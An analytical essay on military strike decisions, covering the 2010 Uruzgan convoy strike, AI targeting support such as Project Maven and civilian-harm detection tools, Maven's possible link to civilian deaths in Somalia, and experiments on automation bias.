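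The special forces team's joint terminal attack controller had made up his mind about the vehicles before the Predator arrived. At 04:55 he told the gunship crew that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". According to Holder, the only link between the vehicles and the intercepted calls was that they were in the same area. The gunship's cameras could not show whether the passengers had weapons, so the controller asked the Predator crew to look.

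From then on, reports of a possible threat tended to become stronger as people passed them along, while reports of possible civilians tended to become weaker. The table shows how four of these reports changed, with timings and wording from Geographical Imaginations.

| Subject | Early report | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 05:34: one man had a "possible" rifle | 05:36: a headquarters log in Kandahar recorded 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. About 06:30: a helicopter officer spoke of trucks with heavy weapons |
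| Children | 05:36–05:38: analysts reported one child, then two | 05:38: the pilot reported "two possible children". About 07:40: he reported one adolescent |
| Urgency | About 05:45: the ground commander requested aircraft as a precaution | By about 06:15: the helicopter crews believed that the troops were already in a firefight |
| Direction | 07:10: analysts thought the vehicles were leaving | The Predator crew never passed this assessment to the controller |

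The first report of a child annoyed the Predator crew. The sensor operator demanded a still picture and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. He later told investigators that the crew used the word "possible" when it was unsure of an analyst's report. But the analysts had already called the rifle "possible" when they reported it, and the pilot added the word only to their report of the children.

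Two hours later, he again reported two possible children. The controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers, and the sensor operator guessed they were about 12. The analysts agreed to "adolescents", then reduced the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder notes that people changed how they described the scene during this exchange, although the scene itself had not changed.

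The vehicles had turned west, away from the obvious route to Khod, which should have prompted a bigger rethink. The ground commander blamed the turn on two jets that had flown over and alarmed the passengers. But in the transcript, the sensor operator describes the convoy as heading west at 06:40, apparently several minutes before the jets arrived. At 07:08 the controller thought the vehicles were either trying to circle round and attack his team from the side or avoiding a fight.

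The lead analyst followed the route on a digital map. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that she was a civilian contractor, which surprised the general who investigated the strike. She wrote in the chat that the convoy seemed to be leaving the area, and then that it was "too far away" to be flanking. The coordinator replied that the jets had scared the convoy earlier. The pilot later defended treating the movement as a possible flanking attack, calling this the conservative choice because it protected the troops. But an investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean holding fire.

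Officers in Kandahar could also have corrected the mistake. The captain on the night shift had been in his post for three weeks, and his senior officers were asleep. He made no log entries for two hours after 05:36. Shortly after 08:00, his replacement brought in a military lawyer, who asked how far the convoy was from the troops. A colleague measured 12.8 kilometres. The lawyer saw no hostile act or hostile intent and advised against a strike. The officers then agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

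The ground commander did not know about this plan, and he was becoming more worried. He had heard of newly intercepted calls for fighters to gather, women and children leaving nearby villages, and shooting at a checkpoint to the south. He told investigators that he had informed Kandahar of his intention to attack between 08:20 and 08:30. The captain on duty insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had known. The investigators could not establish who was right, because their transcripts of the ground commander's reports ended at 06:50.

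### What investigators blamed

*U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) gives the conclusions of the U.S. Army investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale. McHale found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation and that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going.

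The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quoted a harsher passage that called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". According to Holder, McHale found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he found that the strike went against the intent of General Stanley McChrystal's order to limit civilian harm. McChrystal, who commanded NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

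*US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making. McChrystal ordered changes to training, including standard terms for crews and troops under stress. McHale recommended dropping the term "military-aged male", which the Predator crew had used for the passengers, because it had come to imply hostility.

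### Overload or expectation?

The investigators did not single out overload, but there are signs of it. The Predator pilot had to fly, follow the chat and talk to the controller while trying to read rough terrain from about 14,000 feet. At one point he swore that he couldn't tell which way the convoy was turning. The ground commander was in a harder position because he had to rely on second-hand reports to judge a convoy he could not see, while his troops searched the village and detained 70 men for questioning that morning. He may well have been overloaded, although nobody measured his workload.

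Overload explains the Predator crew's behaviour less well. The crew read the first message about children within about a minute, argued about it and waited for the analysts to review it. If the crew had simply had too much to read, it would probably have missed such messages. The coordinator also answered the message that the convoy was too far away to be flanking.

The errors also mostly favoured the view that the passengers were hostile. If overload were the only cause, the crew should have lost some reports of weapons as well as some reports of civilians. But it reported a possible rifle almost at once, and when it thought it saw a scuffle in one of the vehicles, it told the controller about possible "human shields" without consulting the analysts. When the crew couldn't see weapons, the pilot assumed that the passengers were hiding them under their clothes, so the passengers looked suspicious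 whether or not weapons were visible.

Two officers who came to the video late reached opposite conclusions. The lawyer in Kandahar asked for a distance and concluded that there were no grounds for a strike. Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer at Bagram, walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" He watched the video without consulting a map, decided that the vehicles were closing in on Khod and telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. When investigators pointed out that an icon on the screen had shown the vehicles' direction, he admitted that he had missed it. Only the lawyer had looked for a fact that could prove the suspicion wrong. Neither officer had spent the night handling messages, so saturation does not explain why they disagreed.

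Holder argues that the crew and the controller treated the rules of engagement as a list of things to find before they could attack: weapons, adult men and threatening movement. In his view, this gave them a reason to interpret what they saw as meeting each requirement, but no reason to ask who the passengers were. He doesn't claim that they knowingly described civilians as fighters.

The controller's remark about getting "enough to engage" supports this reading, but Holder overstates it when he writes that the crew never visibly considered harm to civilians. Geographical Imaginations reports that the pilot asked how the possible presence of children and human shields would affect the rules, and that the sensor operator mentioned proportionality. They still assumed that the other passengers were Taliban. Holder accepts that one case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

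Expectation and overload can reinforce each other, because people with too little time have to ignore something, and they are likely to ignore whatever doesn't fit what they expect. Expectation accounts for most of the Predator crew's errors. The ground commander may have been overloaded, and poor communication kept the lawyer's advice from reaching him. A lighter workload would have helped him more than it would have helped the crew, who had already read and rejected the warnings.

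### Why more video can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Once the Florida analysts realised how many people and vehicles they had to follow, their commander doubled the staff at every position. More people were now watching, but they all had the same narrow view from the same drone, so any agreement among them was not independent confirmation of what the video showed.

As an invented example, suppose a commander thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a vehicle is hostile. A blur that looks like a rifle then appears on the video, and such a blur is twice as likely to appear if the vehicle is hostile as if it is not. The chance rises to one in three. If three people report the blur and the commander treats their reports as independent, the chance seems to rise to two in three. But if all three are looking at the same blur on the same video, the second and third reports add little,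 and the chance is still close to one in three.

Something similar happened in Uruzgan when the analysts reported a second weapon. The pilot remarked on how often their messages matched his own radio calls and took this as confirmation, but he and the analysts had watched the same pictures. According to Holder, the passengers had no weapons, so both were wrong. The analysts were right about the children and the direction of travel, so neither they nor the crew were consistently the better judges.

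Watching for longer can also make a crew more confident without giving it much better evidence. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, eight hours of video made the strike cell more confident in its suspicion, although little of what it saw distinguished the driver from a civilian.

Crews watching video can also forget what the camera cannot show. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators watched several figures run into a Hamas compound at Gaza's harbour and identified them as Hamas fighters. Missiles then killed four boys aged 10 and 11. Israel's attorney general later accepted that an observer on the ground could easily have seen that they were children, but held that the law required judging the attack by what the person who approved it could see from the air. The government told Israel's High Court that the forces could not have identified them as children. Yet the forces had used the same video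 to check that no civilians were present. If a camera cannot distinguish a child from an adult, not seeing a child on the screen is very weak evidence that none is there.

Video is still useful to crews. Senior officers told the Los Angeles Times that drones had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, though the newspaper added that video can prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they see. In Uruzgan, the video was good enough for the analysts to see children before the strike, and within six minutes of the attack someone watching reported women in the wreckage.

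Accuracy improves most when a second source can contradict the first. Sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one picture, can help if the sensors detect different things. In Uruzgan, a map was enough to show that the convoy was not closing in on the troops, and stopping and searching the vehicles, as planned, would have shown who was inside.

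## What automated decision support does

Software can easily measure the distance between a convoy and the nearest troops, or compare today's photograph of a house with last week's. Militaries now also use it for harder parts of a strike, including proposing what to attack and with which weapon. Someone still has to judge the result, and what that involves depends on what the tool does and at which stage of the strike it is used.

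Cockpit tools show their output directly to the crew, who know roughly which sensors it comes from. Command-post tools serve analysts and staff, who may be thousands of kilometres away. The crew may receive only a set of coordinates, a short description and a picture. They may never learn that an algorithm first picked out the target, how high the software ranked it or which warnings an analyst dismissed.

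The table sets out six common functions, although many systems combine several of them.

| Function | Input | Output | Who sees it | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing sensor tracks | Radar, infrared and radio-signal detections, and positions sent by other units | One symbol for each object, with its position, speed and likely identity | Aircrew | Whether the symbol stands for one real object, and whether the identification is good enough |
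| Recognising objects | Drone or satellite imagery | A box around an object, with a label and often a confidence score | Image analysts, sometimes a drone crew | Whether the label is right, and what the object is doing there |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Detections, intelligence reports and the commander's priorities | An ordered list of proposed targets | Targeting staff and commanders | Whether each target is lawful and worth attacking |
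| Matching weapons to targets | The target's location and construction, and the aircraft and weapons available | Suggested pairings | Weapons planners and operations staff | Whether another weapon or a later attack would spare more civilians |
| Spotting civilians or changes | No-strike lists, recent imagery, phone locations, news and social media | Warnings about people or protected buildings | Targeting officers and, in some proposals, the crew | Whether to accept the warning, and whether to delay or stop |
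| Drafting courses of action | Targets, forces, orders and time limits | Several possible plans | Operations staff | Which plan to use, if any |

### Merging sensors in the cockpit

A modern fighter such as the F-35 carries a radar, infrared cameras and receivers that pick up other radars' transmissions. Fusion software works out which detections come from the same object, combines them to estimate where the object is and how it is moving, and compares its characteristics with a library to suggest what it is. The pilot then has one symbol to watch instead of several.

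Fusion can also improve accuracy. If two sensors have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, and those errors are independent, the best combined estimate has an error of:

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Combining two independent measurements that are each accurate to about 100 metres therefore gives a position accurate to about 71 metres. But if the second measurement is really the first one, relayed by another aircraft over the data link, it adds no information and the error is still about 100 metres. Unless the software recognises the duplicate, it will overstate the accuracy of the position. People make a similar mistake when they count three reports of the same blur as three pieces of evidence.

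The software can also join the wrong detections. If two cars pass under a bridge and come out in a different order, it may attach the first car's history to the second. The symbol on the screen looks the same whether or not the match is correct. Fusion identifies some things much better than others. A radar site transmits a distinctive signal, but nothing in a signature library distinguishes a lorry full of fighters from one full of farm workers.

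### Uncrewed wingmen

The U.S. Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025, and both were still test aircraft at the end of that year. The Air Force intends the jets to fly themselves while a fighter pilot gives them tasks, at first mainly in combat against other aircraft.

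Uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed one would spare the pilot some risk but add decisions. The pilot has to choose where to send each one, how much danger to expose it to and whether to trust what its sensors report. If one flies ahead, it may have the only clear view of a target, so the pilot would be clearing an attack based on that aircraft's picture. Someone must also decide beforehand what each aircraft should do if it loses its radio link.

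The extra messages also take up the pilot's attention. If two uncrewed wingmen each send two questions a minute, a pilot who can deal with 15 items a minute has time for only 11 others.

Such an aircraft counts as an autonomous weapon when the pilot assigns it an area and its software picks and attacks targets there, but not when the pilot picks the target.

### Recognising objects in video

Developers train recognition software on thousands of images in which people have labelled vehicles, weapons or buildings. The software then searches new footage for similar patterns and gives each match a score. Someone must set the threshold score at which the software alerts an analyst. A lower threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alarms.

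Because military objects are usually rare, even a very accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 are military. The tool finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or about 100 civilian vehicles. It has classified about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but only about 15 percent of its alerts are right.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without an explanation of what it measures. The best-known figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for this kind of software, come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises an article that draws on the book, reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.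 That could mean that the software missed most of the objects or that most of its detections were wrong. The difference matters because a false detection can give analysts a mistaken target to attack, while a missed object leaves them no worse informed than they were without the software. The figures also describe early models, so they are poor evidence of how well the 2026 versions work.

A correct detection can still lead to a disastrous strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, describes an attack near Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American cameras were watching his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third,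 Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was deciding that the vehicle was hostile, which a detection cannot establish. But the detection drew a commander's attention to men he might otherwise never have noticed, during a raid, when he had little time to find out who they were.

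Errors can also build up when one tool feeds another. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told Democracy Now! that the algorithms at each step of targeting have very low reliability and pass their errors on. If four successive steps were each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 41 percent of the time. People can improve on that by checking the output at each step. If they see only the final recommendation, they have to find an error that may have arisen three steps earlier.

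### Ranking targets and matching weapons

At a headquarters, recognition software is one of many sources of information. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes systems that collect sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply records, orders and social media in a shared store. For an officer who directs artillery and missiles, such a system can list likely threats, suggest which to attack first and name the units best placed to do it. Once the officer has decided, it can also write and send the order.

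One screen can therefore cover work that separate groups of staff used to do. This saves time but removes some of the handovers where a second group might have noticed a mistake.

A target can rank near the top of a list even when its identification is doubtful, which makes the ranking easy to misread. In an invented example, software multiplies a target's military value by the probability that the identification is right. A suspected commander with a value of 10 and a probability of 50 percent scores 5, and so ranks above an ammunition truck with a value of 4 and a probability of 90 percent, which scores 3.6. Before relying on the ranking, an officer needs to know what went into the score, and must still check positive identification separately.

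Ranking software can also supply targets when analysts run out of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a Washington Post investigation that found the Israeli military used AI to generate new targets in Gaza after exhausting a list compiled over years. The military also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Israel maintains that analysts make the final decision and comply with the law. But if commanders raise the limit when they adopt the software, more people can die even if every identification is correct.

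Weapon matching depends on information such as which bombs are in stock and which aircraft can carry them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that individual units keep much of this information in slides and spreadsheets that a central system cannot read. They consider access to it a bigger obstacle than writing the software. If a spreadsheet is out of date, the system may recommend a weapon that has already been used.

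The top suggestion also depends on what the designers chose to optimise. If they ranked pairings by speed, a large bomb on the nearest jet may come first, far above a smaller bomb on a jet half an hour away. The duty to take precautions may require the smaller bomb. Someone therefore has to consider lower-ranked options or include expected civilian harm in the score.

### Drafting courses of action

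A course of action is an outline of which forces will do what, and in which order. Software can draft one by searching combinations of aircraft, weapons and timings, or by generating it with a language model.

In June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 805th Combat Training Squadron in Nevada tested a tool that gave real-time recommendations to teams handling dynamic strikes. The Air Force wanted to reduce the teams' mental load and speed up parts of the six-step sequence from "find" to "assess". In the DASH experiments, which also began in 2025, the Air Force compared human teams with software on the same simulated battle-management problems. The software produced many more plans than the people did, and took seconds rather than minutes. Officers acknowledged that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

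Speed is fairly easy to measure in such a test, but error rates need more care. Suppose software drafts 300 plans and 5 percent are unworkable, while a human team drafts ten and 10 percent are unworkable. The software has the lower error rate, but staff must find 15 bad plans among its drafts and only one among the team's. Any comparison of speed should include the time this takes. Simulated problems also usually identify the enemy in advance, so a high planning score is little evidence that the software would have sent aircraft after the right people.

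A tool that looks only for the quickest way to destroy a target would not suggest waiting, which may be the best plan. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town opened fire on it from four directions. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he feared for the people in the surrounding houses and could see that the fire was having little effect. The two pilots held back, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later.

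### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The name "Maven" refers to two things. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the software staff use to see the results, along with much other information. According to Shabibi, Maven combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text to detect threats, follow targets and study people's routines. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

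The U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting. By early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) had licences for it. Bot Mutiny reports that the deputy secretary of defense has since told Pentagon leaders that it will become a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget. Britain is developing its own targeting and decision-support programme, ASGARD, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*.

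Language models have a narrower role than news coverage might suggest. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes how the system used Anthropic's model Claude to turn intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. An officer then reviews the system's recommendations and either authorises a strike or passes the file on for further approval. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, a period that ended in early September, so accounts from the spring may describe a model that the system no longer uses.

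Rewording a report can affect a strike. In Uruzgan, staff passing on a report of a "possible" rifle left out the word "possible." A language model can do the same when summarizing a report, and the summary will read just as smoothly. Anyone reviewing a strike should compare the summary with the original.

American officials have said little about which attacks involved Maven. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

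Maven also reportedly helped find targets in Iran in 2026. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* includes an Airwars analysis comparing the first 100 hours of that campaign with the coalition's war against Islamic State. The United States and Israel declared that they had hit more targets in those 100 hours than the coalition had in its first six months, which implies a daily rate more than 40 times as high. But two large air forces were attacking a state whose bases they had studied for years, so the difference does not measure what Maven added.

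The table gives the origin of the most useful public figures.

| Figure | What it measures | Origin | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Staff for the corps' targeting in 2022, compared with the Iraq war in 2003 | A 2024 study by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins researchers, repeated by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | It covers artillery and missiles, which are simpler to plan than air strikes, and leaves out errors |
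| 20,000 | Active users in 2025 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses military imagery | It does not show how many of them work on strikes |
| More targets in 100 hours than in six months | Targets that the United States and Israel declared hit in Iran | Airwars, March 2026, in Newswav | It counts attacks, not software recommendations |
| Below 30 percent, at times below 10 | Detection accuracy of the first models in difficult conditions | Manson's 2026 book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny | The models are old and the measure is unclear |

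None of these figures shows how often officers rejected targets that Maven proposed. That rate would be more useful for judging human control, especially alongside the time officers spent on each decision. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. How well the final decision works as a check depends partly on whether the officer gets any of the saved time to make it.

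### Tools that look for civilians

The same techniques that find targets can also find people whom an attack might harm. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand cases of civilian harm that CNA, the research organisation once called the Center for Naval Analyses, had studied. They proposed four kinds of alert as a starting point:

- People have entered the area around the target while the crew was concentrating on the target itself.
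- The scene has changed since staff made the collateral damage estimate, for example because more cars are parked outside.
- The vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following.
- A red cross, red crescent or other protected symbol is visible.

Australian forces have tested automated recognition of protected symbols in field experiments. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that a symbol does not prove a site is protected, because a site can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the symbol. The alert is meant for cases in which nobody noticed the symbol.

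They also concluded that several such tools might have helped in Kabul in 2021. An alert about people entering the area might have drawn attention to the child whom investigators later found in the video, but not to anyone hidden from the camera. An alert about swapped vehicles would not have corrected the main mistake, which was misjudging what the driver was doing.

Palantir has built software that is closer to an automated paper search. Its engineers showed it at an exhibition in Washington in 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described how it works. The user draws a circle around a proposed target, and the software searches sets of data for schools, hospitals, homes and similar places inside the circle. The no-strike list is always one of those sets. Commanders choose the other sets, the size of the circle and how many times staff must repeat the check before a strike.

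Because the no-strike list can be out of date, a second Palantir tool uses AI to search sources that staff rarely have time to review, such as aid workers' reports, news videos and social media posts. It can also use mobile phone locations. When it finds signs of civilians, a targeting officer confirms or rejects the findings, and confirmed findings can go into the next check.

An empty result from either tool may mean that nobody lives near the target, or that the residents have no phones and no journalist has visited. A shop that became a shelter the night before will not be on any list. Rejected warnings are worth keeping because they would show a reviewer what the officer knew and chose to discount.

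Neither source measures how many lives these tools save. Lewis and Ilachinski offered proposals, and Palantir was demonstrating a product. The proposals are still useful because they are based on how crews have killed civilians. Palantir's tool has already been built, and the U.S. Air Force uses the application that contains it, but the magazine does not report how often targeting officers turn on its optional AI features.

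David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations over Afghanistan, welcomes such tools but doubts that a lack of information was the main constraint. Planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He also thinks the tools would be of little use in a war with China, in which an air force might have to attack thousands of targets a day, many far from civilians. A defence official who spoke to the magazine disagreed, arguing that speed and jamming would put civilians at greater risk in such a war and that even a small reduction in harm would be worthwhile.

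Lewis and Ilachinski themselves had doubts about motivation, because in 2022 they saw no military seeking equipment mainly to protect civilians. Armed forces bought precision weapons to hit targets more reliably, and these weapons help protect civilians only when the target has been chosen correctly.

### Did civilian harm in Somalia rise because of Maven?

Advocates of targeting software often argue that it will reduce harm by making strikes more accurate. Shabibi tested that claim against Airwars' records from Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

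The table compares the two years on either side of Maven's arrival, using counts that Bot Mutiny took from the full article. Deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the United States | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
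| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the higher number of strikes, and the other 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

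That second part is also less certain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). This is an increase of roughly six percentage points, but with so few cases the standard error of the difference is about five points, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) dates the loosening of American targeting rules to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where the "near certainty" standard of 2013 no longer applied. Lower-ranking officers could approve attacks, and the military relied more on private contractors. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that the annual rate of strikes had tripled since April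 2017, so the increase began before Maven was in use.

The "before" period also includes those nine months under the looser rules. Comparing strikes from April to November 2017 with later ones would be more informative, since the rules were similar and only the later strikes could have involved Maven. But there would be even fewer cases, and commanders may have become more used to their new freedom over time.

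The later history of American strikes also suggests that politics determines their pace. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 American strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 in the first part of Trump's second term. Strikes fell sharply under Biden while Maven was spreading through the American military. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an Arab investigative journalism network reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and similarly linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept. That link is also a correlation, but the rules fit the timing in Somalia better than the software does.

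Maven may have caused part of the rise in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. If so, an analyst who adjusted for the number of strikes would remove some of Maven's effect. Looser rules and better detection can also reinforce each other, because a commander with permission to attack more people still has to find them.

The casualty data also have limits. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that American forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the U.S. military admitted to two. The deaths in the two periods Shabibi compares, which end in December 2019, total at least 104, well above Airwars' earlier minimum of 71. Airwars must have added or reassessed cases since 2020, or counted them differently. If reporting from Somalia improved over those years, some of the apparent increase could come from better records.

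The study therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from those of policy and tempo, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. It is stronger evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia much safer. If that were true, the harm per strike should have fallen unless the new rules cancelled out the benefit, but the recorded harm rose. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contained no figures.

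Properly testing Maven's effect would require a record for each strike of whether the software detected or ranked the target, which rules applied, who approved the attack and what happened to the people nearby. Researchers could then compare similar strikes with and without Maven. Even the Pentagon may be unable to do this because, according to Newswav, the United States may not record its use of AI in individual strikes. The lack of such records would also make it harder to establish Maven's part in the 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran.

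## How people treat a machine's recommendation

An officer who receives a target nomination from software can accept it, reject it or investigate further. Militaries often cite this review as evidence that a person made the decision. The review protects civilians better the more wrong nominations the officer rejects, but each sound one rejected also hinders the operation.

### Too much reliance and too little

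Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on wrong advice, as when software labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher and the analyst agrees although the video shows crates of fruit. They may also miss something because the software did not flag it. A crew whose software is meant to warn of people near a target may stop searching the picture themselves and overlook a family that the software also missed. Errors of this second kind are harder to find afterwards because they leave no wrong recommendation in the file.

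The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Simply teaching people to distrust software is therefore also unsafe.

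The same person can accept a wrong recommendation or disregard a correct one, depending on the conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Time pressure and a heavy workload make checking harder, so people probably fall back on whichever answer comes to them first. That would be the software's label for an analyst with no opinion about a vehicle, and their own judgement for the Vincennes crew, who thought they were under attack.

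It also matters whether the software waits for an operator to confirm its advice or acts unless the operator stops it. In the second design, an operator who is distracted for ten seconds in effect accepts the advice.

### An experiment in nine countries

Experience affects people's reliance on recommendations in a less obvious way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer.

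The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after more than 25 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

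Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. These rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty or fatigue.

A bigger problem is that the main measure does not distinguish between participants who corrected a mistake and those who abandoned a right answer. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on advice, but only partly whether they relied on it too much, which is automation bias.

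### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course had emailed 529 cadets taking it and offered a little extra credit for taking part. The researchers compared the participants with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

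The error measures use only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation. The table gives the main results. The last two rows cover all difficulty levels and both human and AI advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
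| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the source was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the source was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the better measure of automation bias because it leaves out rounds in which the advice was right. By that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the uncertainty is considerable. The 95 percent interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

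Differences in skill at recognising aircraft may explain part of the gap. The public scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and someone who is guessing loses little by deferring to an adviser. A significant difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They count 229 cases of aversion among the cadets in 516 rounds. Random assignment should have made the advice correct in about 258 of those rounds, so a count of 229 would mean that the cadets rejected correct advice almost 90 percent of the time. There were only two possible answers, so a cadet who rejected correct advice must first have chosen the wrong one.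 Cadets who scored 77 percent in practice are unlikely to have done that so often. The count seems to include cases where a cadet chose the right answer, the software recommended the same one, and the cadet kept it.

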